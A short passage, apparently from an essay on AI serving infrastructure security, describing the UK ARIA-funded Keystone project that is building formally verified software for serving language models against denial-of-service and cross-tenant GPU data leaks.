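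A British project is nevertheless aiming at that layer. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a collaboration with Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that is building software to serve language models with machine-checked guarantees. Its funder, the UK research agency ARIA, reasons that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a checker examines the proofs. Keystone's concerns include attacks that take a service down and failures that mix up the data of tenants who share a GPU. A hypervisor proof covers neither, since both happen inside one serving engine. If Keystone succeeds, its software could close much of the framework route, which is easier to attack than the hypervisor. Operators would benefit only if they switched to it from vLLM and SGLang and kept its protections turned on.
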